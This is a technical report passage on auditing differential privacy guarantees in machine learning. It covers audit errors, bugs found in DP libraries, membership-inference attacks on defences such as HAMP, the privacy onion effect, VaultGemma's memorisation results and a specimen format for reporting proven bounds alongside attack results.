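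An audit can measure a higher ε than a correct claim states if it plants several canaries and tests for all of them together. In the randomised response survey, each person's answer has an ε of ln 3, or 1.10. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether two people's true answers are both "yes" or both "no". The probability that both report "yes" is 9/16 in the first case and 1/16 in the second, so the attack measures an ε of ln 9, or 2.20. The guarantee still holds, because it covers one person. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record allows up to kε for a group of k records. Planting the same canary several times has the same effect.

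The measured value can also exceed the proven one when the audit and the proof use different adjacency relations. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a pure add/remove guarantee of ε allows up to 2ε for a replacement. With Gaussian noise at a fixed δ, ε can more than double. For the CIFAR-10 settings, the add/remove bound of 7.45 corresponds to about 18 under replacement, so an audit that replaces records could measure 10 even if nothing is wrong. The two relations are easy to confuse because the literature uses both. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* points out that the original trade-off-curve analysis of DP-SGD used replacement, while the usual accounting for Poisson sampling uses add/remove.

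Annamalai and colleagues avoided this mistake in their shuffling audits by using zero-out adjacency for both shuffling and Poisson sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) explains that add/remove adjacency doesn't work for shuffling into equal batches, because the number of records has to stay the same. Using replacement adjacency for shuffling alone would have made the comparison with Poisson sampling unfair.

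An audit can also refute a stronger claim than the one stated. When Annamalai and colleagues audited shuffled training at a claimed ε of 1, 1,000 observations were enough to show a violation of the full trade-off curve for Poisson sampling. This showed that the trainer hadn't used Poisson sampling, but it didn't refute the pair ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, which permits much stronger attacks for most false positive rates. Refuting the pair took 10,000 observations and a false positive rate below 5%.

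The measured value can also exceed the proven one by chance, especially when a tester chooses the threshold on the evaluation data. False alarms are most likely when the proven bound is tight, because even a small upward error then exceeds it. Running many audits also raises the risk, since at 95% confidence up to 5 in 100 valid audits may wrongly reject a correct bound. The remedy for a small excess is to repeat the audit on new models, with the attack and threshold fixed beforehand.

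More data won't fix a false assumption about the trade-off curve, such as treating randomised response as Gaussian. *Curator Attack* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a related fault in Delta-Siege, an auditing tool. The tool assumes a particular relation between ε and δ, and can reject a valid claim if the mechanism follows a different one.

### When an audit finds nothing

*Curator Attack* is mainly about the opposite error. It tests four tools that see only a mechanism's outputs, and finds that every one of them passed some overstated claims. The paper attributes this to rare outputs, which the tools ignore or can't measure accurately. A dishonest organisation can exploit this by putting the leakage in those outputs. These examples show that each tool can miss a false claim, but not how often this happens in practice.

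Suppose a survey program uses randomised response but, once in 1,000 runs on average, prints the respondent's true answer with a note saying it is true. No finite ε holds for this program at δ = 0. A tester who runs it 200 times has an 82% chance of never seeing the note. A tool that ignores outputs whose probability is below 1% would miss the problem however many times it ran the program.

An audit that is too small can also miss ordinary errors. Suppose a Gaussian mechanism has a claimed ε of 1 but a true ε of 4 at δ = 10^-5. With 200 runs on each side, even the best possible attack would typically give a lower bound of only about 0.7, so the audit wouldn't refute the claim. One-run audits have a similar weakness, because their bounds can stay well below the true ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that allowing a δ above zero may widen that gap. In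 the 5,000-canary example from section 5, the best attacker would get a lower bound just under 2 when the true ε is 4, so the audit couldn't refute a claim of 2.

An audit's result also depends on the choice of datasets. *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (2025) describes such audits as testing "point" differential privacy, the guarantee for one chosen pair of neighbouring datasets. A program that passes for that pair may fail for another.

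In the shuffling study, an audit failed to detect a false privacy claim when the attacker could dictate only the canary's gradient, because every measured value stayed below the claimed ε. When the attacker could also dictate one more gradient in each batch, the audit refuted the claim for the same kind of training.

### Testing the components

Ordinary software tests compare a program's output with the expected one, which doesn't work when the output includes random noise. NIST's *Differential Privacy Bugs and Why They’re Hard to Find* points out that a correct program and a faulty one could both return 42. The two programs differ in how often they return each value. Detecting that difference can take an impractical number of runs if the program is long and has many noisy steps.

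*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* describes a method that uses access to the code to avoid this problem. Most errors are not in the functions that add the noise but in the code around them, which computes the statistic, its sensitivity and the amount of noise. The method checks that code with two runs:

1. Run the program on one dataset, and record the input, settings and output of every function that adds noise.
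2. Run it on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, but make each of these functions return its recorded output.
3. Check that the program calls the same functions with the same settings, and that their inputs differ by no more than the declared sensitivity.

Reusing the outputs removes the randomness, so any unexplained difference between the runs must come from the data. For instance, a program might publish twice the number of records but declare a sensitivity of 1. With three records the input to the noise function is 6, and with four it is 8. The difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity, so the error is visible without the many noisy results an output test would need. If the tester doesn't trust a noise function, an extended version of the method runs that function alone many times, which takes far fewer samples than testing the whole program.

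The authors applied the method to 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. They report that the audits took only a few days in total. Several of the errors are simple once someone points them out:

| Library | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Clips the data, then computes covariances from the unclipped data | One outlier can exceed the declared sensitivity by any amount |
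| Diffprivlib | Uses only the lower limit of a feature to compute a sensitivity | For a feature between 0 and 100, the code gets 0 instead of 10,000 |
| MOSTLY AI | Applies two noisy steps but counts one | Reports ε and can spend 2ε |
| Synthcity | Uses a noise formula that can equal zero | Can release an exact value |
| dpmm | Takes the range of possible values from the private data | One extreme record can change which values the output may contain |

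Most of these errors have no measured ε to compare with the claimed one. The method shows that a step breaks the conditions of the proof, but not how much an attacker could learn from the final output. In principle, the program could discard the affected value before releasing anything. Not every error weakens privacy. For example, a wrong formula in SmartNoise SQL made the reported ε higher than necessary.

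This kind of test covers only the datasets and code paths that the tester tries, and the audit stopped at the first bug found in each implementation. The test requires control over the program's random numbers, which rules out some hardware generators and makes distributed systems difficult to test. It would not have caught a flawed proof if the code implemented it faithfully. However, it is practical to run whenever the code changes, and the maintainers of several audited libraries have agreed to do so.

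## Whether weak attack results can support a privacy claim

Developers who can prove only a large ε, such as 8 or 10, often add that attacks on their model failed, and conclude that it protects people better than the proof suggests. The measured value can't establish this alone. A lower bound of 0 means that the true ε is at least 0, which is true of every mechanism, including one that publishes all its data. To get from failed attacks to a claim of protection, the developer needs further premises:

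1. The attacks represent what real attackers would do with the access they would have.
2. The tested records include the most exposed ones.
3. Future attacks will not be much stronger.
4. Nobody tuned the defence to the tests.

The audit must also be large enough to detect leakage (section 7).

### HAMP and the label-only attack

HAMP is one of the unproven defences from section 4. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2023) proposed it on the theory that all membership attacks exploit a model's excessive confidence about its training data. HAMP reduces that confidence in two stages. During training, it labels a picture of a dog with a lower probability for "dog" and spreads the rest over the other classes, instead of labelling the picture as certainly a dog. When someone queries the finished model, HAMP replaces the output probabilities with ones the model produced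 for random noise, rearranged so that the classes keep their original order. The predicted label stays the same, but an attacker can no longer see how confident the model was.

Chen and Pattabiraman tested HAMP on five datasets against nine attacks, including LiRA and several that use only the predicted label. They assumed that the attacker understood the defence and knew half of the training data. On average, HAMP reduced the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% by 94% and reduced accuracy by less than half a percent.

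Less than a year later, Aerni and colleagues broke HAMP with a label-only attack (section 4), which checks whether the model classifies shifted and flipped copies of an image correctly. They used models trained with and without the image to learn which patterns of right and wrong answers indicate membership. The attack works because a model that has memorised an image tends to give the memorised label even when the image shifts a little, and HAMP never changes the label.

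On random CIFAR-10 images, LiRA had a TPR of 2.1%, and the new attack's TPR was almost three times as high. On mislabelled canaries, the new attack's TPR was 28.5%, so the choice of records mattered at least as much as the choice of attack. Chen and Pattabiraman had already tested the general idea of the new attack, with an attack that checks whether altered copies of an image keep their label, but they had not tested the records that a model is most likely to memorise.

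Even 28.5% may be too low. LiRA's TPR on the canaries was more than twice as high when Aerni and colleagues switched off the stage that replaces the probabilities. They suspect that label-only attacks that use more computation could close this gap.

Developers can also be wrong about what kinds of records datasets contain. The designers of SELENA conjectured that datasets are unlikely to contain the mislabelled near-duplicates that defeat it (section 4). Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10, including a bird labelled "airplane" that closely resembles another bird in the dataset.

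### The privacy onion effect

If a few records are much more exposed than the rest, an obvious remedy is to delete them and retrain. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this on CIFAR-10. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the data, without differential privacy, and ranked all 50,000 images by how often LiRA guessed their membership correctly. Then they deleted the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the experiment.

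| Images attacked | Training data | TPR at an FPR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | Drawn from all 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 least exposed | Drawn from all 50,000 | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000 | Drawn from these 45,000 only | 0.6% |

If deletion had affected only the deleted images, the TPR would have fallen to 0.1%. It fell only to 0.6% because some previously safe images became exposed. Carlini and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, where removing one layer exposes the next.

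Experiments ruled out several simpler explanations for the effect. Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. Measurement noise was not the cause either, because 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same across two separate sets of 100,000 models. The effect seems to be local. For one image, deleting ten others raised the attack's accuracy from 66% to 81%. One plausible explanation is that a model can learn an unusual image partly from similar ones, and has to memorise it once they are gone.

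Some images react less strongly. For ten random images, deleting the 25 most influential others raised the attack's average advantage only from 34 to 42 percentage points. But for ten of the safest images it rose from 2 to 14 points, so a good result may not hold after the data change. Carlini and colleagues conclude that an audit applies only to the exact dataset tested. People who withdraw their data could expose others, and an attacker might request deletions for that purpose. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, adds that audits find the records that are currently easiest to attack, which may not be the ones the model has memorised most.

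A proven ε doesn't have this weakness, because it holds for every dataset. If the trainer deletes some records and trains again with the same privacy settings, the same ε still applies to each remaining record. However, the leakage from the two models adds up if the trainer publishes both.

### Attacks that do not exist yet

The history of DP-SGD audits suggests that attacks will probably improve, since better audits raised one measured value more than fivefold in two years (section 6). A developer who had relied on the earlier value to release a model could not have recalled the copies.

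Aerni and colleagues point out that computer security often relies on methods without proofs, such as the AES cipher and the SHA-3 hash function. This is a fair defence of unproven methods in general, but confidence in AES and SHA-3 rests on years of public attempts to break a fixed algorithm, whereas HAMP failed within a year. The result of a privacy audit also depends on the training data, which differ for every model.

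### The case for measurement as a goal

Modi and colleagues accept that failed attacks don't prove future ones will fail, but still want designers to aim for low measured values. One reason is that measurement can reflect the actual threat model. The tester can leave out attacks that the trainer has made impossible, for instance by publishing only the final model, while the standard proof gives the same ε whether or not those attacks are possible.

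Their other main reason is that measured leakage can fall while the proven bound stays the same. In their view, a decade of research has produced no algorithm with a better trade-off between proven privacy and accuracy than DP-SGD. If two training methods have the same proven ε and similar accuracy, a developer loses nothing by choosing the one that resists known attacks better. They also hope designers will defeat the current attacks and auditors will respond with stronger ones. If an algorithm kept resisting these attacks, theorists would have a reason to look for a proof.

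This limited argument is convincing because it only compares methods and does not claim that any of them is safe in absolute terms. The comparison can still be wrong, because the ranking of defences can depend on which records the tester attacks (section 4).

### A filter that keeps the proof

To show that such improvements are possible, Modi and colleagues extended DP-SGD with the filter mentioned in section 6. At regular intervals, the filter scores the training examples, usually by the largest entry in each example's gradient, and permanently drops the few with the highest scores in each class. In the main experiments, it dropped between 6.5% and 10% of the data over 100 passes.

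Dropping data based on private information could easily break a privacy proof. This filter doesn't, because each score depends only on the example and on the models trained so far, which the proof already treats as visible to the attacker. Suppose four examples score 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the filter drops the top two, leaving 5 and 3. If Jessie's record is also present and scores 8, the filter drops 9 and 8, leaving 7, 5 and 3. The two filtered datasets still differ by one example, now the one that scored 7. This makes them neighbours, so the usual bound applies to the next training step and the accountant can add up the steps as before.

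A rule such as "drop every gradient more than twice the average" would not work, because Jessie's record could shift the average and change whether many other examples' gradients are dropped. The proof also requires an algorithm, such as DP-SGD, that does not depend on the order of the examples.

The table gives measured values at a proven ε of 10, with 400 models for each test.

| Canary | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter |
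|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Adversarial image | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| ClipBKD | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

These values depend on both statistical shortcuts from section 5, which make the values of 0 more convincing but also inflate the apparent improvement. With the direct formula and separate models for choosing the threshold, the ClipBKD audit on MNIST certified at most 0.2 even without the filter.

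In three of another 25 comparisons, with proven values from 2 to 10, however, the measured value rose, which Modi and colleagues attributed to the small number of models. When they planted 500 mislabelled images at once in CIFAR-10, the filter caught about three quarters of them, and the measured value for the whole group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67. Some results also varied considerably between experiments. With a blank image on the small CIFAR-10 network, they measured 0.46 without the filter, 0.43 when the filter ran after every pass and 1.39 when it ran after every tenth pass.

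Test accuracy usually fell only slightly, by less than one percentage point in all six comparisons in the table and by at most 1.5 points in 24 of the 25 others. The exception was a model trained on shopping records at a proven ε of 10, whose accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1%.

### How far the tests fit the filter

The filter is meant to detect examples with unusual gradients, and testers design canaries to have them. When the filter works, it deletes the canary early in training, so the audit compares two groups of models that hardly used the canary. A measured value of 0 is then good evidence that the filter detects this kind of canary, but much weaker evidence about privacy for the 90% or more of records that the filter keeps.

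The comparison with HAMP has the same problem, because the attack again used mislabelled images, which the filter is good at finding. Modi and colleagues repeated the label-only attack and got the same TPR of 28.5% against HAMP, but only 0.95% against their filter, which they ran without DP-SGD's noise for this test. The result supports their conclusion that the filter doesn't depend on hiding confidence.

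They also tried to defeat their own filter. In one experiment, they altered an image step by step to keep its gradient below the filter's threshold while still making it detectable. The filter still caught the altered images, but later, after about 17 of the 100 passes at best instead of 6. The image they chose for a full audit was also a weaker canary than the original.

An attacker who could choose the gradients directly did much better. Modi and colleagues planted 500 canaries with large gradients and 600 with slightly smaller gradients in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. When the filter removed the first group, it exposed the second, which raised the measured value for all the canaries together from 4.43 to 27.26. This value can exceed the proven ε of 10 without contradicting it, because the proof covers one record and the audit tested 1,100. The result shows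 that removing some records can expose others under DP-SGD too, at least when the attacker has this much control. Attempts to produce the same effect with ordinary inputs failed because the attacker couldn't control the size of the gradients well enough.

To address the onion effect, Modi and colleagues trained 500 models on MNIST with a blank canary and 500 without, then looked for signs of leakage in the model's loss on every other training image. No other image gave a value as high as the canary had given without the filter. As they describe it, however, only the canary's presence varied between the two groups, so the experiment tests whether the loss on other images reveals the canary. It can't show whether an attacker could detect those other images, because every model started with all of them in its training data. Testing for the onion effect would require including and excluding the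 remaining images at random, as Carlini and colleagues did.

Modi and colleagues say the measured value is "not a formal security guarantee against all possible privacy attacks" and advise readers to treat it as a measure of vulnerability to the current set of attacks.

### Who the filter removes

An example can have an unusual gradient because it is mislabelled or comes from a group that is rare in the data. Modi and colleagues tested this on a version of MNIST with coloured digits. The model had to tell even digits from odd ones, and within each class most digits had one colour and a minority had the other.

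| Minority share of each class | Minority examples removed (even, odd) | Majority examples removed (even, odd) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100%, 100% | 1.2%, 1.1% |
| 5% | 27.6%, 21.4% | 0.3%, 0.6% |
| 10% | 12.2%, 8.6% | 0.5%, 0.8% |
| 25% | 4.3%, 3.2% | 0.8%, 1.1% |

The filter removed every example from the smallest minority and reduced the model's accuracy more for minority groups than for majority groups. Modi and colleagues reply that the disparity is mild when minorities are large enough or the filter removes few examples. They also think any method that prevents memorisation will cause some disparity, because models memorise minority examples more. Without the filter, the measured ε was 1.15 for a canary from the minority and 0.04 for one from the majority, although the stricter statistics did not support either value.

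Their reply explains the disparity but doesn't remove the harm. The medical models in section 4 disproportionately exposed patients from under-represented groups. A filter of this kind might protect these patients by deleting their data, but the resulting model would then be less accurate for patients like them. The measured ε does not reflect this drop in accuracy, and neither does overall accuracy if the group is small.

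### What a large ε still rules out

A model with a large proven ε may still protect privacy, because ε is only an upper bound on leakage. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) summarised earlier research as showing that settings with limited accuracy loss provide "little effective privacy". However, the DP-SGD models described in Section 4 had an ε in the thousands and resisted attacks better than heuristic defences of similar accuracy. Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend DP-SGD even to developers who don't need a meaningful guarantee. At an ε that large, the evidence of protection comes entirely from attacks, so it depends on the same premises as the evidence for HAMP.

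An ε of 8 or 10, by contrast, still rules out some serious harms. Suppose one training record contains a random nine-digit number that appears nowhere else. An attacker would have a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the number if the model were trained without that record. Training on the record raises the chance to at most e^ε times that, plus δ. At δ = 10^-5, the limit is about 1 in 77,000 for an ε of 8 and 1 in 31,000 for an ε of 10. An attacker who wrongly flags only one non-member in a million can identify at most 0.3% of members at an ε of 8, and 2.2% at an ε of 10.

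The same guarantee does little to protect a fact that is easy to guess, although the full trade-off curve often gives a much lower limit (section 3). Where a limit applies, it covers minority and mislabelled records as well as typical ones, and still applies when someone invents a better attack.

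## What a joint report should state

Google published both a proven bound and an attack result for VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters that it released in September 2025. Google trained the model from scratch with DP-SGD on the same 13 trillion tokens of text it had used for an older model, Gemma 2. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10, with one sequence of 1,024 tokens as the privacy unit. They also took about a million samples from the training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. The same test detected memorisation in every non-private Gemma model, at lower rates in newer versions.

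### What Google's test can show

The million prompts do not give a lower bound on ε, because Google would also need to know how often a model would produce a text it had not trained on, which corresponds to the false positive rate. Nobody knows this rate for ordinary web text, but testers can calculate it for random text that they plant, such as the nine-digit number in section 8. VaultGemma's guarantee allows at most about a 7.5-in-a-billion chance of completing such a number correctly, so a single correct completion would be strong evidence against the guarantee.

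For text that occurs in only one sequence, the proof implies a result near zero. If a model would almost never produce the text without training on it, the guarantee limits the chance that a model trained on it will produce it to roughly δ. In a million prompts of this kind, the expected number of successes is at most about 0.0001. A success would have pointed to an error in the code or the proof, so finding none is a useful check for large errors. Google goes further in the model card, writing that the result "strongly validates" DP-SGD's effectiveness in preventing the model from retaining individual examples.

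A million samples is also a small part of the data, since the 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences. If the samples were drawn at random from these and none showed memorisation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the memorisation rate would still be 3 per million, or about 38,000 memorised sequences.

### Text that occurs many times

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that Google mostly sampled text that was likely to occur only once, which language models almost never memorise. They tested 14,460 passages that a model is more likely to memorise, each 100 tokens long and occurring at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. They left out passages whose first half has more than one continuation in the Pile, and passages with a lot of internal repetition. They prompted several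 models with the first half of each passage.

| Model | Second half reproduced exactly | Reproduced with up to 10% edits |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8%. In one case the model correctly completed a hash, a long string of random-looking characters that it was very unlikely to produce by chance.

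VaultGemma's rate is about 30% lower than those of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, but neither is an ideal comparison. Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B had different training data. VaultGemma is also a weaker model, and may reproduce less text for that reason alone. It answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia benchmark, compared with 40% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. Diwan and colleagues also counted copies of each passage in the Pile, so they don't know how often each one occurs in Google's data.

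Their criticism of the sampling is fair, but Google's test could detect memorisation, since it found some in all the non-private models. Together, the two tests suggest that DP-SGD greatly reduced memorisation of typical text but had less effect on text with many copies. We would expect this from a guarantee for single sequences.

Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is". Two completions contained details that matched public information about real people. They caution that these matches are not calibrated evidence of memorisation, because they can't check whether the details were in the training data.

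### The guarantee for several copies

Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate privacy units. Their pipeline could sample the same document up to seven times, although it sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times. The web also contains many duplicates.

A guarantee for one sequence implies a weaker one for k sequences. Removing the first copy changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Removing the second copy multiplies the result by up to e^ε again and adds another δ, and so on. After k copies, the total ε is kε, and the total δ is

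δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For VaultGemma, this gives:

| Sequences containing the text | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10^-10 |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10^-10 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10^-7 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 |

At ten copies the guarantee is nearly worthless, and from thirteen copies it excludes nothing, because a δ of 1 permits any outcome.

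This formula holds for every mechanism, so it can be far too loose for a particular one. VaultGemma's batches contained 517,989 sequences on average. If there were 12.7 billion sequences in total, each had a chance of about 1 in 24,500 of joining any given batch. Ten copies would then appear in about 41 of the 100,000 batches, with less than a 1% chance that any batch contained two of them. The copies would therefore almost never move a batch's gradient sum by more than one sequence could. A rough calculation on this basis gives an ε of about 7 for ten copies at the original δ of 1.1 × 10^-10. At a δ of 0.008, the same calculation gives an ε of less than 1, while the generic formula gives 20.

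By the same calculation, if the training data contains ten copies of a passage, no attack's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than about 20 percentage points. With a hundred copies the limit is above 90 points, which leaves little protection. VaultGemma could therefore reproduce a passage that appears on hundreds of web pages and still satisfy its guarantee.

### Items for the proven bound

The most important item is the privacy unit. An author whose blog fills 50 sequences has 50 units in VaultGemma's training data, and the guarantee for one sequence does not cover facts the author repeats in all of them. Near and Darais (2023 draft) recommend making everything one person contributed the default unit. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's *VaultGemma* announcement, agree that this would be better when the data map clearly to users, but consider sequences a natural choice for Google's mixture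 of documents.

Readers also need the neighbouring relation, because switching from removing a record to replacing it can more than double ε (section 2). VaultGemma's accounting uses zero-out adjacency, which replaces a sequence with a blank. This choice avoids the dispute in section 7 about dividing by the number of records when that number is secret, as long as the trainer treats it as public.

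A report should give δ together with the number of units. VaultGemma's δ is slightly more than 1 divided by the number of training sequences, 12.7 billion. By themselves, the published ε and δ would therefore allow a mechanism that releases one training sequence at random. DP-SGD doesn't do that, but readers can only rule it out if they know how DP-SGD works. If the trainer converted the bound from another form of differential privacy, Near and Darais advise giving the original parameters too, so that readers can convert to whichever δ they need.

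A joint report should describe the sampling that the code actually used. Sinha and McKenna write that the team first loaded data in uniform batches, then switched to Poisson sampling to get the best guarantee with the least noise. The final version pads or trims each batch to a fixed size, and Sinha and colleagues used an accounting method designed for this padding and trimming.

Even so, an outsider can't fully check the accounting. Dreben (2026), in *Two numbers from VaultGemma*, lists six details missing from Google's public materials:

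- the clipping length
- the way the code normalises gradients
- the sampling rate
- the version of the accounting library
- the exact revision of the released weights
- the version of any system that outsiders query for tests

The privacy calculation depends on the sampling rate. The clipping length cancels out, although an auditor would want it to check the code. With the sampling rate of 1 in 24,500 estimated above, the published noise multiplier of 0.614 and 100,000 steps, a rough calculation gives an ε of about 1.7, which is within the stated limit of 2.0. If the dataset had fewer sequences, the rate and ε would both be higher. Google could settle this by publishing the sampling rate.

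The report should name the accountant because different accountants can give very different privacy bounds for the same training run, as the CIFAR-10 example showed. Sinha and colleagues name theirs, which tracks the full privacy loss distribution.

A report should also list every other use of the private data. For VaultGemma, Google used an existing tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and Sinha and colleagues state that it is not private. They chose the training settings using many smaller runs, including runs at seven learning rates for each configuration. Their ε is for the final run, and they don't describe how they accounted for the earlier ones, if they did. The extra leakage may be very small because only a few settings carried over, but readers need to know whether the guarantee includes it.

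Finally, a single pair of ε and δ leaves out most of the trade-off curve, and VaultGemma is an extreme case. The published pair would allow an attack's TPR to exceed its FPR by 76 percentage points, while the curve, computed with the assumed sampling rate, limits the gap to about 2 points for one sequence. An attacker who has a 10% chance of guessing a fact without the model, where the fact occurs in one sequence, could reach 74% under the pair but only about 11% under the curve. Sinha and McKenna write that in such cases "VaultGemma essentially does not know that fact". The curve supports this for most facts, but ε = 2 does not.

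A short table of TPR limits at several FPRs would be safer than μ for summarising VaultGemma's curve. μ would work well for many DP-SGD runs, but VaultGemma's noise multiplier is well below 2, the lower end of the range in which Gomez and colleagues found a reliably close fit.

### Items for the attack

The description of an attack should start with the attacker's access and number of attempts. Diwan and colleagues only sent prompts to the finished model, and their rate of exact reproduction depended on whether they tried once or five times. Someone with the model's weights could calculate the probability of each continuation without having to generate it.

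The choice of records can matter even more. VaultGemma's memorisation rate was zero on Google's samples and 7.6% on frequent passages. An audit report should therefore describe the canaries, how the tester selected them and how many other candidates they tried. It should also state whether the canaries are ordinary records, because the most exposed records may be much easier to detect.

A joint report should state the number of training runs separately from the number of records tested. The guarantee concerns randomness in training, and Google's million prompts all went to one model, so the answers reflect only one training run. One-run audits deal with this by flipping a separate coin for each canary (section 5), which Google's test did not do.

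The report should also explain how the tester chose the threshold and the attack, and whether they did so before or after seeing the results. If the tester picked the best of several attacks, the stated confidence level should account for that selection.

A confidence level is useful only if the reader knows which end of the interval it refers to. The "empirical epsilon" of Melis and colleagues, for example, is the upper end of an interval (section 5).

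Raw counts let readers repeat the calculation with a different method. A standard audit needs four: how many models the tester trained with and without the canary, and how many of each the attack flagged. These fit on one line, but reports often omit them and give only the final ε.

The last item is the highest ε that the audit could have certified, which depends on the mechanism as well as the sample size. Suppose Google had planted 100,000 canary sequences in VaultGemma's training data for a one-run audit. At the assumed sampling rate, even the best attack allowed by the proof would probably have certified an ε below 0.1. A measured value of 0.05 would then not indicate whether the true ε is close to 2. The audit could still have exposed a serious error, such as far too little noise.

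### Putting the two results together

The two numbers are directly comparable only if they use the same δ and the same privacy unit. If an audit plants ten copies of a canary, the report should compare its result with the bound for ten copies. If the proof covers everything a person contributed, the audit should add or remove all of it.

Putting the proven bound and the attack result on a common scale also helps, because two values of ε at a small δ can look further apart than the attacks they describe. The simplest scale is the TPR at the attack's own FPR. The tester can state how many members the attack flagged and the most that any attack could have flagged at that FPR under the proven bound. Readers who prefer ε can convert both rates to operationally equivalent values (section 3).

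The table below is a completed example for a hospital model that classifies scans. The model, the hospital, the audit and the counts are invented, but the privacy settings come from the CIFAR-10 run, so the limits are realistic.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| **Proven bound** | |
| Privacy unit | One patient, who contributes one scan |
| Neighbouring datasets | A blank replaces one patient's scan |
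| Bound | ε = 8.2 at δ = 10^-6, for 50,000 patients |
| Training | DP-SGD, noise multiplier 9.4, 2,000 steps |
| Sampling | Poisson, rate 0.328, in both the code and the proof |
| Accountant | Privacy loss distribution, library version 1.4 |
| Other uses of the data | None; the hospital chose all settings using public images |
| Trade-off curve | μ = 1.57; TPR at most 6.4%, 22% and 61% at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 10% |
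| **Attack** | |
| Access | Can plant one scan and query the final model; can't choose gradients or starting weights |
| Canary | A mislabelled scan, the most exposed of 20 candidates |
| Training runs | 400 to choose the canary and threshold, then 1,000 new runs with the canary and 1,000 without |
| Choice of test | One attack, with its threshold fixed before the 2,000 new runs |
| Raw counts | Flagged 110 of 1,000 models with the canary and 20 of 1,000 without |
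| Measured lower bound | ε ≥ 1.1 at δ = 10^-6, with 95% confidence, from the direct formula |
| Highest ε the audit could certify | About 2.5 with the best attack the proof allows |
| **Comparison** | |
| Same scale | At an FPR of 2%, the attack had a TPR of 11%; the proof allows 31% |
| Meaning of the gap | The true ε is at least 1.1, with 95% confidence, and at most 8.2. The audit is not evidence that it is far below 8.2. |

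Without the row for the highest certifiable ε, a reader might conclude that the model leaks much less than the proof allows. The gap between 8.2 and 1.1 is 7.1, but with 1,000 runs on each side, even the best possible attack would have left a gap of about 5.7. The hospital can't tell from this audit whether the remaining 1.4 is there because the attacker's limited access protects patients or because this attacker could have used a better attack.

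The specimen would be harder to complete for a large language model, because nobody can train one 2,000 times. For a one-run audit, it would list the numbers of canaries, guesses and correct guesses instead of the counts of models. If the tester runs only a memorisation test, the row for the measured lower bound should read "none". The report can still give the memorisation rate, with the source of the passages and the number of times each one occurs in the training data.

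### Existing guidance and registries

No existing convention covers all these items. The closest thing to official guidance on proven bounds is NIST's Special Publication 800-226, finalized in March 2025. NIST says the final version expands on the draft and makes its language more precise. The draft, by Near and Darais, describes a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε at the top and the privacy unit, the correctness of the algorithms, security and data collection below it. They advise readers to examine every level, and to compare values of ε only if the privacy units and δ are the same. The draft has sections on threat models and implementation errors, but none on measuring leakage with attacks or reporting the results.

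*How to DP-fy ML*, a 2023 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues, has a more specific checklist for machine learning. Under this checklist, trainers should state the privacy unit, the neighbouring relation, the accountant, the outputs that the guarantee covers, whether it includes hyperparameter tuning, and whether assumptions such as Poisson sampling held in practice. The checklist covers nearly all the items that a joint report needs for the bound, but it has no equivalent items for an audit.

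Public registries collect such details for many deployments. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed an "Epsilon Registry" in 2019, mainly so that organisations could learn from each other's choices of ε. Before one existed, there were only informal lists, such as *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* on the blog Ted is writing things. The main part of that list includes only projects with published privacy parameters and a published unit. *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, from the Harvard-based project OpenDP, describes a more structured version that began with 21 deployments. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) points out that several of the decisions organisations make when they apply differential privacy can each greatly affect privacy or usefulness.

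OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* sorts entries into tiers by how much detail they disclose, not how well they protect people, so a deployment with a very large ε could still rank highly. NIST also plans to host a registry, with a target of about August 2026 according to slides by Howarth, who works there. The draft plan in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) lists how to complement a proof with a measurement of leakage among the questions practitioners still struggle with. A registry can help by showing what others did, but that won't establish which tests are adequate.

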